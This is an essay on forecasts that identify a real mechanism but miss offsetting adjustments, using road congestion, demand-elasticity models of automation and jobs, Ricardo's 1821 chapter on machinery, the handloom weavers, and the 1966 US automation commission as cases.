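# Right mechanism, wrong outcome: a recurring failure in forecasts about advanced AI

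## What it means to get the mechanism right and the outcome wrong

Many forecasts about technology start from a real cause. Power looms did replace weavers, and software that writes code does take over some of the work of programmers. But the outcome also depends on how prices, workers, firms and governments respond, so a forecaster who leaves those responses out can describe the cause correctly and still be wrong about the result. Economists have argued over this since the early Industrial Revolution, mostly in disputes about machines and jobs. The best-known forecasts about artificial intelligence, from mass unemployment to AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop, could be wrong in the same way.

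Road widening is an everyday example. A city adds a lane to a crowded motorway, and its planners expect shorter queues because the same cars now have more room. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, compared 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 and found that driving on interstate highways rose in proportion to total lane length. Residents drove more, commercial traffic grew, and people moved to cities with plenty of roads. Duranton and Turner concluded that building more roads is unlikely to relieve congestion.

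The planners were right that more lanes give each car more room. That cause-and-effect link is the *mechanism* their forecast rests on. The *direct effect* is what the mechanism would do if nothing else changed, which here is a faster drive. The extra traffic is an *adjustment*, a response by prices, people, firms or governments that changes the direct effect. An adjustment that shrinks, cancels or reverses the direct effect is an *offsetting adjustment*; others make the direct effect larger. The *net outcome* is the direct effect and all the adjustments together, for a named group at a named date. Both must be named because a wider road may do little for a commuter who was already stuck on it but a good deal for a family that could move to the city because of it, and the results may be quite different in the tenth year than in the first week.

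Knowing a mechanism is therefore far from enough to know the outcome. In *A plea for mechanisms* (2010), Jon Elster described mechanisms as familiar causal patterns that start under conditions we generally don't know, or lead to consequences we can't determine, and wrote that they "allow us to explain but not to predict."

In the motorway example, the missing adjustment shrank the effect. A missing adjustment can also reverse an effect or delay it, and both happened in the American cotton industry. US mills took up the power loom in 1814. According to Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Together, these changes imply roughly three times as much work, and employment did grow rapidly. A forecast in 1814 that the loom would cut the number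 of mill jobs by 1900 would have been wrong about the direction of the change. The same forecast for 2011 looks much better, because makers of broadwoven cloth employed only 16,000 production workers that year, compared with more than 300,000 in 1958, though imports account for part of that fall.

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and count on an adjustment that comes late or never. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) criticises the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity (output per hour worked) always raises wages. David Ricardo held this belief until he changed his mind about machinery. Wages in Britain did eventually rise with productivity, but by many of the estimates cited in the paper, this took longer than an average working lifetime.

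### A formula for jobs

Bessen explains the rise and fall of cotton jobs largely with one number, the *price elasticity of demand*: the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose that productivity in an industry rises by a factor *a*, that wages stay put, and that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to buyers. The price then falls to 1/*a* of what it was. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, buyers take *a*^*e* times as much. Each unit now needs only 1/*a* of the labour, so

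employment after ÷ employment before = *a*^*e* ÷ *a* = *a*^(*e* − 1).

If productivity rises fourfold, the price falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers take 4^0.5 = 2 times as much. Employment halves, because making twice as much at four times the output per hour requires half the workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, buyers take 4^1.5 = 8 times as much, and employment doubles. With an elasticity of exactly 1, employment doesn't change. The mechanism and the direct effect are the same in all three cases.

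Under this formula, faster progress does not change whether employment rises or falls, so a technology's speed alone does not imply that it will destroy jobs. A sixteenfold rise in productivity would cut employment to a quarter at the lower elasticity and quadruple it at the higher one.

The trouble is that elasticities move. Bessen's estimates, which he describes as very rough, fall in all three of the industries he studied:

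| Industry | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation is that people value some uses of a good much more than others. Almost anyone would pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but people buy cloth for draperies only when it is cheap. While cloth is expensive, many needs are unmet, so each price cut leads people to buy much more. Once most needs are met, a further cut increases sales very little. An industry can therefore add workers for decades and then shed them, even if automation continues at the same steady pace throughout.

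The formula leaves out a great deal, so it is useful mainly for showing what a forecaster has to know. Firms that face little competition may keep the saving as profit instead of lowering the price in proportion. Bessen lists close substitutes, the business cycle, new products and foreign trade among the things his model ignores. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that as households grow richer, they may want more health care but no more fridges. Demand can therefore grow in one industry and stall in another whatever happens to prices. Incomes can also fall, which is a harder problem. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), where total spending depends on what workers earn, better AI raises output and lowers the price in proportion. The sector as a whole gets no extra revenue, though each firm can still gain by automating ahead of its rivals.

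The most serious omission is who does the additional work. More demand for a product helps workers only if making more of it still takes people. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for an occupation to grow as its tasks get cheaper: demand must be price-elastic, and technology must be a relatively poor substitute for human labour. The second condition used to be easy to meet. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation. But he limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace people completely in many more occupations.

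*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers can fill vacancies, including those for new jobs. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula gives a gain in jobs, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and slower hiring contributes more to the rise than layoffs do. At an elasticity of 4 the rise is 0.7 points, and at 8 it is 0.3, which is statistically hard to tell from zero. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from a simulation, but the threshold of 1 clearly depends on people filling the new jobs.

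The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies much the same condition to AI as people use it today: employment or wages can rise if demand grows at least as much as output per worker. It reports that most experiments in real workplaces found productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent. If productivity rose 30 percent across a whole industry, the formula would give about 12 percent fewer jobs at an elasticity of 0.5 and 14 percent more at 1.5. However, the measured gains are for particular tasks, and the gain for a whole job would usually be smaller.

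### Automation and new tasks

Bessen's formula treats a machine as making each worker more productive, but often a machine takes over a task from workers instead. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) start from that case, which they call *displacement*, and follow its effect on the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour. The wage bill equals value added (roughly, an industry's output minus the inputs it buys) multiplied by labour's share of that value added.

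The wage bill is value added multiplied by labour's share, and automation changes both. Displacing workers lowers their share, while lower costs raise value added, which creates demand for people in the tasks that machines still don't do. Suppose an industry has value added of 100 and automation cuts the workers' share from 60 to 50 percent. If value added rises to 110, the wage bill falls from 60 to 55. If it rises to 130, the wage bill rises to 65. The workers' share falls equally in both cases, so whether demand for labour falls depends only on the size of the cost saving.

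Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore conclude that the machines that threaten jobs most are mediocre ones. They call these "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which are good enough to replace people but not good enough to save much money. The saving also depends on how much the displaced workers were paid, so the same machine can raise the demand for labour in a country where workers are scarce and expensive, and lower it where they are cheap.

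*New tasks* are work that did not exist before and that employs people. They raise labour's share as well as output, and in this account they explain why two centuries of automation have not confined people to a shrinking set of old jobs. As American farms mechanised, labour's share of farm value added fell from 33 percent in about 1850 to 17 percent in about 1870. Farming was then about a third of the economy, yet total demand for labour rose. Activity moved into industry, which spent more of its value added on labour, and industry's labour share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890 as factories and offices created new kinds of work.

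The record since the Second World War is less comforting. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987 displacement lowered US labour demand by 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent, nearly offsetting the loss. From 1987 to 2017 displacement lowered it by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. They didn't count the tasks directly. They inferred both figures from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and capital costs can't explain, attributing falls to automation and rises to new tasks, so the estimates could include the effects of something else that changed labour's share. Still, the later period suggests that new tasks won't always offset displacement, and the theory doesn't guarantee that they will appear soon enough or in sufficient numbers.

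### When past patterns stop holding

A forecast can fail even when it builds in measurements of how people have adjusted in the past. The economist Robert Lucas explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He criticised the practice of fitting a statistical model of the economy to past data and then using it to simulate a new policy. The equations in such a model summarise decisions by households and firms. Those decisions depend on expectations, which change when policy changes. Equations that fit the past very well can therefore stop holding once the government acts on them.

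Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. Some economists concluded that a government could permanently raise employment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas supposed instead that a seller who sees his own price go up can't tell at once whether customers want more of his product or all prices are rising, so he produces more when prices rise faster than he expected. Extra output then depends on the gap between actual and expected inflation. If people expect 2 percent inflation and get 5, output rises. If the government keeps inflation at 5 percent, people come to expect it and the extra output disappears. The pattern in the old data was real, but it depended on people not expecting the higher inflation that the policy would make permanent.

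The response can instead amplify the effect. Lucas also looked at a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. With plausible numbers, a credit that firms expect to end soon raises investment about seven times as much as one they expect to last, presumably because they hurry to buy before it ends. An analyst who assumed that firms always treat a credit as permanent would underestimate the effect of a temporary one.

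Lucas thought his argument mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts, which had a good record. He also thought people's responses are easier to predict when a government follows a stable rule that everyone understands. The risk of error is greatest when a forecaster assumes an old pattern will hold in a situation that gives people a reason to act differently.

### Forecasts and warnings

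Sometimes the forecaster leaves the response out on purpose, to give a *warning* of what will happen unless someone acts. A *forecast* is instead a statement of what will happen given the responses the forecaster expects. The two can contain the same number, and readers often confuse them.

In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, published on 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". They thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour even without government orders. They used the estimates as a baseline for comparing policies, and the comparison led them to recommend measures strong enough to make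 case numbers fall. A lower death toll after lockdowns does not refute estimates that assumed no response. Testing them requires examining their other assumptions, such as a death rate of 0.9 percent among the infected and 2.4 new infections from each early case.

A public prediction can cause its own failure. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a "self-defeating prediction", and Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* illustrates it with the twentieth-century warnings of mass starvation, which helped to spur the research that raised farm yields. Forecasters who ignore this possibility tend to be too gloomy, which Stefan Schubert calls "sleepwalk bias". But anyone whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can claim afterwards that it was only a warning, so forecasters should be judged by what they wrote at the time, including any conditions they attached.

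### Five questions for any case

Five questions help distinguish three cases: the forecaster overlooked an adjustment, the forecaster wrongly counted on one, or people heeded a warning.

1. What exactly did the forecaster predict? The answer needs a quantity, a group and a date, and it needs to say whether this was a forecast or a warning.
2. What was the mechanism, and did it in fact operate? If it didn't, the forecast failed for a more ordinary reason.
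3. Which adjustment did the forecaster leave out, or wrongly assume?
4. What happened, to whom, and by when? An average can improve for decades while the people who lost their work never recover.
5. Could the forecaster have known?

The last question is meant to prevent judging by hindsight, and its answer can change over time. A planner who promised shorter queues in 1955 had to rely mainly on studies of single roads. Anthony Downs proposed his law of highway congestion in 1962. After Duranton and Turner measured the effect across a whole country's cities, the same promise was much harder to excuse.

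## Ricardo on machinery and the handloom weavers

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, publicly changed his mind about how machines affect workers. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor", a line that Acemoglu and Johnson quote as typical of his early view. He retracted it two years later in "On Machinery", a new chapter in the third edition of his *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

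Ricardo began the chapter with the view he was giving up. If better machines let the same number of workers make four times as many stockings, but people buy only twice as many, half of the stocking workers lose their jobs, as in the employment formula at an elasticity of 0.5. Ricardo had never denied this. But he had reasoned that the capital that used to pay those workers still existed and that its owners would want a return on it, so they would hire the same number of people to make something else. He had also expected these new goods to find buyers, because Adam Smith had observed that people can eat only so much, while their desire for clothes, houses and furniture seems to have no limit. He had therefore concluded that money wages would not fall and that workers could buy more with them as goods became cheaper.

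Historians of economics call this the compensation theory. According to *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019), the theory supports a belief in market efficiency that Ricardo's later theory puts in doubt. As a forecast, it lacks a date by which the stocking workers will have new jobs.

### The arithmetic of 1821

To show what was wrong with this view, Ricardo imagined a capitalist with a capital of £20,000 who farms and manufactures necessities. Buildings and tools make up £7,000, and the other £13,000 is a stock of food and necessities that supports his workers for a year. That year they produce food and necessities worth £15,000. He keeps £13,000 for the next year's wages and consumes £2,000, a 10 percent profit on his capital. Ricardo called the £15,000 the gross produce and the £2,000 the net produce.

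Now the capitalist sets half of his workers to build a machine. He pays everyone as usual, so nobody suffers that year. But the other half produce only £7,500 of food and necessaries. The machine is also worth £7,500, so after consuming his usual £2,000 he still owns £20,000 of capital: £7,000 in buildings and tools, £7,500 in the machine, and £5,500 in food and necessaries. Only the £5,500 can support workers, so he has to cut his workforce by about 58 percent.

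| £ | Before | While building the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages for the year | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5,500 |
| Output of food and necessaries | 15,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| The capitalist's profit | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Fund for next year's wages | 13,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 |

From then on, the machine and the smaller workforce produce £7,500 a year, enough to cover wages and the same profit as before, so the capitalist has no reason to care that gross produce has halved. The old argument relied on the stocking maker's capital being "still in being". That is true here too, but much of the capital is now a machine, which can't feed workers. Ricardo traced his mistake to assuming that whenever the income of landlords and capitalists rose, the country's gross income would rise too.

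The harm in this example comes from how the capitalist pays for the machine. *The Machinery Question*, an encyclopedia entry on the debate, points out that the argument would hold even if the new machines were identical to those already in use, as long as nobody saved extra to build them.

Ricardo's numbers also depend on assumptions he didn't state. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, looked for assumptions that would make the numbers work exactly. In their main reconstruction, the economy isn't growing, and the machine is useful only on one grade of land, better than the worst in use. Output on that land goes up, but its landlords take the gain as rent, so profits stay at 10 percent. They write that economic growth would absorb the displaced workers, leaving only a temporary slowdown and some short-lived unemployment. The strict assumptions serve mainly to isolate the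 problem, so Freni and Salvadori don't conclude that it is rare.

Ricardo added a case in which total output rises but workers still lose. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food of fifty of them could support horses instead, which would give him a larger crop. He switches, and unless his income rises enough to employ the fifty men as well as the horses, there are more workers than jobs. The fifty can't go back to farming, though Ricardo thought some might find work in manufacturing or as servants.

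Ricardo went further in a letter of 30 June 1821, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote. He wrote that if machines could do every kind of work, there would be "no demand for labor", and only people who could buy or hire a machine would be entitled to consume anything. This differs from his argument about the £20,000, in which workers lose their jobs because machines are expensive to build, and new savings can hire them back. In the letter, nobody needs workers, so new savings would buy more machines.

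### The offsets in Ricardo's own chapter

Ricardo considered several adjustments that might help the workers. Machines make goods cheaper, so a capitalist can live as well as before and save more, and with more capital he can hire more people. If the machine were so productive that the net produce alone contained as much food as the gross produce once had, he could employ everybody again. Workers would also gain from lower prices. The rich would hire more servants, which Ricardo thought better for workers than spending on carriages and furniture. He had supposed a machine "suddenly discovered, and extensively used" only to make the principle clear. In reality, he wrote, inventions come gradually and mostly affect how people invest new savings, rather than drawing away capital that already pays wages.

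He also firmly opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad, where it would employ no British workers. He added one gloomy prediction, that the demand for labour would grow more slowly than capital. He expected population growth to make food more expensive, which would force wages up and make machines more attractive.

Ricardo left open the details that determine whether the offsets are large enough. Freni and Salvadori calculated the effect of one offset, landlords' spending. In their version of the example, 7,500 workers who each earned one unit of corn lose their jobs. If the landlords spend their extra rent on luxuries that need only labour, total employment recovers once the machine yields 8,250 extra units of corn a year. If making the luxuries takes as much equipment per worker as farming does, recovery is certain only above 165,000 units, twenty times as much.

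Ricardo wrote that he wished to prove only that machinery "may be attended with a diminution of gross produce", and that workers would suffer whenever this happened. Elsewhere in the chapter he made stronger claims, calling machinery "often very injurious" to labourers and saying that workers who thought it frequently harmed them were not merely prejudiced. His invented example shows only that such harm is possible, so it can't support "often" or "frequently". Freni and Salvadori, who stress his caution, note that he never said machines must reduce employment.

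Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Ricardo argues both sides of the machinery question in this chapter, and his readers divided accordingly. Thomas Malthus and J. R. McCulloch took the chapter as support for workers who opposed machines, while John Stuart Mill and, much later, John Hicks took it as a rebuttal to them. McCulloch, who regarded Ricardo as his master, wrote to him in June 1821 that the argument was only hypothetical, but that people who hated machinery would ignore that and invoke his authority.

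### Senior's objection

The economist Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), restated the example by counting workers instead of pounds. A capitalist starts each year with enough to pay 26 workers. Twenty of them produce the next year's wages for all 26, and six make goods for him. He then has ten of the twenty build a machine. The other ten produce wages for only 13 that year, so the wage fund halves. It never recovers, because the machine, with seven workers to run and repair it, also produces wages for only 13.

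Senior accepted Ricardo's logic but attributed the harm to the cost of building the machine, not to its productive power. If the machine could produce wages for 30 people, it would enlarge the fund as soon as it started running. If the capitalist built it out of his profits, by having five of the six workers who normally served him work on it for two years, the fund would never shrink. Senior thought that real machines were usually far more productive than Ricardo's and that profits or rents paid for many of them. He did not believe there was any recorded case of inanimate machinery reducing a country's total output. Production of cotton cloth for the home market rose from 227 million yards a year in 1816–1820 to 400 million in 1824–1828, while the power loom was spreading.

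Senior made an exception for horses, because they eat food that could otherwise feed people. He wrote that landowners in Ireland were then replacing people with animals and causing much of the country's distress. Five hundred acres that had fed fifty families might feed only thirty if turned into a single farm with ten families and ten horses. He still thought the final result of such a change was always good.

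This is a convincing reply to the £20,000 example, but we can learn little from it about the workers in any one trade. Senior's argument about them was close to Ricardo's old one. Senior had seen a tool in Birmingham that let one man cut as many corkscrews as sixty men had before. He reasoned that some corkscrew makers must have lost their jobs, but that everyone who bought a corkscrew now had money left over for other things, so wages that fell in one trade had to rise in another. He did not say how soon the rise would come, or whether the people who had lost their work would benefit.

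### Spinners and weavers

The cotton industry had already provided much evidence on this. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours by 1780, and only 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn created more work for weavers, who still used handlooms, mostly at home. The trade was easy to learn, and some former spinners took it up. Acemoglu and Johnson report that there were 108,000 handloom weavers in cotton in 1788, and that in the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver may have earned 40 shillings for four days' work. They think Ricardo had this boom in mind when he formed his first opinion of machinery. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but the protests died out, and many economists of the day concluded that other machines would be just as painless.

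They were probably too optimistic even about spinning. The historian Ben Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* (2026), estimates that hand spinning of wool, cotton and flax employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of the British population. Nearly all were women, with some children. Handloom weaving of cotton employed only about a third as many people at its peak. Factories didn't make up for the lost spinning jobs. In 1851, less than 1 percent of the population worked in jobs created directly by the new spinning technology, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

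Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider relied on written reports. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered a government survey on poor relief in 1834, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none. He also traced places that the writer Arthur Young had described around 1770. Women could find work in all of them then, and in more than 40 percent they were spinning. By the 1830s none of these places reported any spinning, and half had only little or irregular work for women. These reports can't yield an unemployment rate, and other changes in the countryside may have contributed, but several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. Cheap yarn created weaving jobs, but many women who lost spinning work never got one.

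For the weavers themselves the boom ended soon after 1800. The figures that Acemoglu and Johnson use, in old pence (240d made a pound), show what happened next:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their average weekly wage | 240d | 99d |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their average weekly wage | 121d | 124d |

By 1830, the year of Senior's lectures, the weavers' wage had fallen to 75d. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The figures are rough, because weavers were paid by the piece and their output varied, and witnesses who wanted help from Parliament had reason to exaggerate. But Acemoglu and Johnson also cite a 1919 history by J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who found supporting evidence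 from a wide range of people, including some with no sympathy for the weavers.

The number of weavers rose by 30 percent while their pay collapsed, so anyone who judged the trade by its number of jobs would have missed the decline. Most weavers had no better work to move to, because cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820 and machines already did most of the spinning. Some also preferred poverty at home to the discipline of a factory. As rates fell, weavers worked longer hours, perhaps 14 to 16 a day, six days a week, by the 1830s.

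It is less clear how much of the early fall in wages was due to machines. Wages were already falling in the first decade of the century, when a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, against 240,000 handloom weavers. The more likely cause in those years is that too many people had crowded into an easy trade, although the sources are inconclusive. The power loom matters more for the 1820s, when it became up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom. By 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms.

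In 1817 the writer John Barton put the case against machinery to Ricardo, who rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson think events later changed his mind. He entered Parliament in 1819, when weavers' protests were at their height, and sat on a committee that heard about the poverty of working people. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has found the moment when he changed his view, and he cited no evidence from weaving in the chapter, where all the examples are hypothetical.

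### When British wages began to rise

The compensation theory could still be right if workers elsewhere gained what the weavers lost, so wages across the whole economy matter as well. Economic historians have argued for decades about when real wages began to rise, and much of the dispute is about how much the cost of living changed. Gregory Clark's figures show little or no increase until well into the 1810s, while those of Charles Feinstein and Robert Allen show stagnation until the middle or late 1820s.

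The choice of wage data matters even more. Acemoglu and Johnson report four estimates of the total rise in real wages from 1770 to 1833. Two use farm wages, adjusted for population changes in each county, and give 8 percent with Allen's prices and 13 percent with Clark's. Feinstein's wages for the whole economy give 21 percent, and Clark's give 40 percent. Even the highest estimate is only about half a percent a year. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's prices, which put them on the pessimistic side, but they point to wide agreement that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. Life in the cities may have kept getting worse until the 1850s because of disease and bad sanitation.

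Wages were also slow to rise for reasons other than machines. War raised the price of grain, harvests were poor, and the population grew faster than ever before. Acemoglu and Johnson also blame laws that barred workers from bargaining collectively, and a political system in which fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. In their account, wages rose later because railways and heavy industry created new tasks, and because workers gained votes and unions.

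Whether Ricardo's early, optimistic forecast was right therefore depends on which workers and which period one considers. Someone who took up the handloom at twenty in 1800 would have been in his mid-fifties before wages in the economy as a whole were clearly rising, and his own trade never recovered. For the weavers, the forecast was wrong for a working lifetime. But the 1821 chapter, if read as a prediction that machines would keep workers poor, was wrong about later generations.

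Ricardo's chapter is a poor example of a simple false alarm, because he named most of the offsets himself and the weavers' incomes were collapsing as he wrote. If anything, he was right that workers could suffer but wrong about how. In his example they suffer when output falls, whereas the weavers grew poorer while the output of cloth soared. His worst misjudgment was to expect a quick recovery. He wrote that the extra savings machines made possible "must soon create a fund" larger than the income the machine had destroyed, and that the demand for labour would then be as great as before, but this did not happen soon enough for the weavers of 1821.

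## The automation scare of the 1960s and the US commission of 1966

The machinery question returned in the United States in the early 1960s, when factories and offices were installing computers and unemployment had averaged more than 5 percent every year since 1958. Two documents from those years are easy to confuse because both discuss automation and a guaranteed minimum income, but their forecasts were opposite.

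The earlier one is *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Lyndon Johnson on 22 March 1964. The committee was a group of writers, academics and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Michael Harrington, who wrote *The Other America*. Two of the three revolutions were in weapons and human rights. The third was "cybernation", the committee's word for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee thought such systems could produce almost unlimited output with very little human labour. It concluded that "the traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken" and asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

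Their argument included adjustments, but most of them made the direct effect worse. People who lose their jobs buy less, so the workers who make what they would have bought lose their jobs too. The signers also considered the usual remedy, in which the government stimulates spending, but they thought it had failed to raise demand fast enough to employ everyone and that doing so would get harder each year. Two of them, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, added in a footnote that machines would fill the new job openings as well, in which case extra demand would not help workers at all.

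The Ad Hoc Committee gave no date for its general prediction, though it dismissed the idea that the change was three or four generations away. More specifically, the signers expected productivity growth, which had exceeded 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, to speed up from then on. They expected private firms to create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if automation spread to services, as many experts thought it would. They also saw no prospect of a substantial fall in unemployment among Black Americans.

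All of this looked wrong within five years. Private employers added about 9 million jobs between 1964 and 1969, and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent. Among nonwhite workers, the category official statistics then used, it fell from 9.8 to 6.4 percent. Productivity growth slowed. The figures for 1961 to 1963 were a poor guide because the economy was recovering from a recession, and output per hour usually rises quickly during a recovery.

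The second document came from a commission that Johnson had already planned when the memorandum arrived. The signers knew of the plan and told him that such tactics seemed "bound to fall short". Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, Thomas Watson of IBM and Walter Reuther of the car workers' union. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, rejected both the "extreme view" that a glut of productivity was about to make paid work obsolete and the view that technological change caused no serious problems.

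The members' first reason was that they could find no sharp break in the pace of change. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2 percent a year since 1947. Outside farming, growth had risen only from 2 to 2.5 percent. In a study they commissioned of twenty major innovations, the typical time from a basic discovery to a commercial product had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 years after the war. The Commission concluded that this was still slow enough for it to identify already most of the discoveries that would matter to the economy by 1975.

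### The unemployment arithmetic

The main reason was a piece of accounting. Suppose people produce 3 percent more per hour than last year. If output stays the same, employers need about 3 percent fewer hours of work. If the labour force has also grown by 1 percent, there are more people looking for a share of those hours. Shorter working hours help a little, because they spread the same work over more people. Put together, and with all the terms in percent a year,

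rise in the unemployment rate ≈ productivity growth + labour force growth − fall in hours per worker − output growth.

Unemployment therefore rises unless output grows at least as fast as productivity and the labour force together, less the fall in hours.

The Commission used this to explain the years that had caused alarm. From 1947 to 1953 output grew by 5.2 percent a year. From 1953 to 1960 it grew by only 2.4 percent a year, while labour force growth rose from about 1 to 1.5 percent a year, and unemployment rose from 2.9 to 5.6 percent. After 1960 output grew by about 4.6 percent a year, and by the end of 1965 unemployment was down to 4.1 percent. The Commission's summary was that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It concluded that technology had determined which workers lost their jobs, but that the number out of work at any one time had depended on how weak demand was.

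The Commission calculated that only 0.4 points more growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising in the 1950s. This is the 2.7-point rise in unemployment divided by seven years, and it is almost certainly too low. It assumes, as a footnote says, that productivity would have grown no faster than it actually did. But firms tend to keep some idle staff in slack years, so when sales pick up, output per hour rises too and the extra output creates fewer jobs than the formula implies. In the Commission's own figures, output growth was 2.2 points higher after 1960 than before, yet the yearly change in unemployment improved by only about 0.7 points, from a rise of 0.4 to a fall of 0.3. At that rate, steady unemployment would have required growth of roughly 3.6 percent, or 1.2 points more than the actual rate. Stimulus could still have kept unemployment steady, but it would have had to add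 about three times as much growth as the Commission calculated.

The formula can't show what caused the unemployment either. Unemployment would have been lower if output had grown faster, but also if productivity or the labour force had grown more slowly or if hours had fallen more, as the members themselves said. They chose output because they thought holding back productivity would be disastrous for living standards. So when they blamed demand, they were partly judging what a government ought to change.

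They had better evidence from the tax cut of early 1964. Many people who disagreed with them thought the unemployed simply lacked the skills for the new jobs. In that case extra spending should have led employers to compete for skilled workers while the rest stayed idle. What happened in 1965 was the opposite:

| Schooling | Unemployment before (%) | Unemployment after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years or less | 7.6 | 5.9 |
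| High school only | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| College graduates | 1.5 | 1.4 |

College graduates had little room to improve, but the least educated also gained most in proportion, as their unemployment fell by more than a fifth. The Commission explained this by comparing the labour market to a queue. Employers hire the most attractive candidates from the front and reach further back only when they need more people. Education can move a person up the queue, but the length of the queue depends mainly on total demand. Spending on the Vietnam War was also rising by then, so the tax cut was not the only cause. This hardly affects the argument about skills, because military spending also adds to demand.

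Ricardo had at first expected the owners of capital to rehire displaced workers without any help. The Commission expected the government to offset job losses by continuing to raise demand, through tax cuts and public spending, whenever private spending fell short of what the economy could produce. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that in 1929 a government committee had described the same basic benefits of rising productivity. By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, which was good reason not to treat the offset as automatic.

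The Commission proposed that the federal government spend about $2 billion to create 500,000 public service jobs for people who would not find work even as demand rose. It also asked Congress to study a minimum income for people who could not or should not work. The Ad Hoc Committee had wanted a guaranteed income because it expected jobs to disappear, whereas the Commission thought the country had become rich enough to afford one.

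### The projections for 1975

The Commission asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government's main source of employment data, to project the job market of 1975. The Bureau assumed, on the members' instructions, that the government would not allow demand to grow slowly again. It set unemployment at 3 percent. Here is how the main figures compare with the official data for that year:

| | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual in 1975 |
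|---|---|---|---|
| People employed (millions) | 70.4 | 88.7 | about 85 |
| Manufacturing jobs (millions) | 17.3 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| Government jobs (millions) | 9.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| White-collar share of employment | 44.2% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |

The projected total was about 4 percent too high, partly because it included workers aged 14 and 15, whom the official count left out from 1967. The manufacturing projection also looks better given that factories employed about 20.1 million people in 1974, more than projected, before the recession cut the number. The projection correctly implied that automation would not empty the factories by 1975.

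It also helps explain where the pessimists went wrong. Ben Seligman, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, argued in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that fast growth had produced no jobs for "the displaced, the young, the unskilled". He wrote that cars, steel, food processing and clothing were mature industries, unlikely to sell enough to replace the jobs they had shed. The Bureau largely agreed about such industries. It projected that from 1964 to 1975 employment would rise by only 6 percent in motor vehicles and 5 percent in primary metals and fall by 5 percent in food, though it would rise by 17 percent in clothing. But it also projected 43 percent more jobs in services and 69 percent more in state and local government, with only about one new job in seven in manufacturing.

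In a later review for the Bureau, *The quality of BLS projections*, Rosenthal (1999) compared a version of these projections that started from 1960 with what had happened by 1975. Total employment grew by 31 percent, against a projected 33 percent, which he judged very accurate. Professional and technical work grew by 73 percent, exactly as projected. The number of operatives and labourers grew by 11 percent, against a projected 18 percent.

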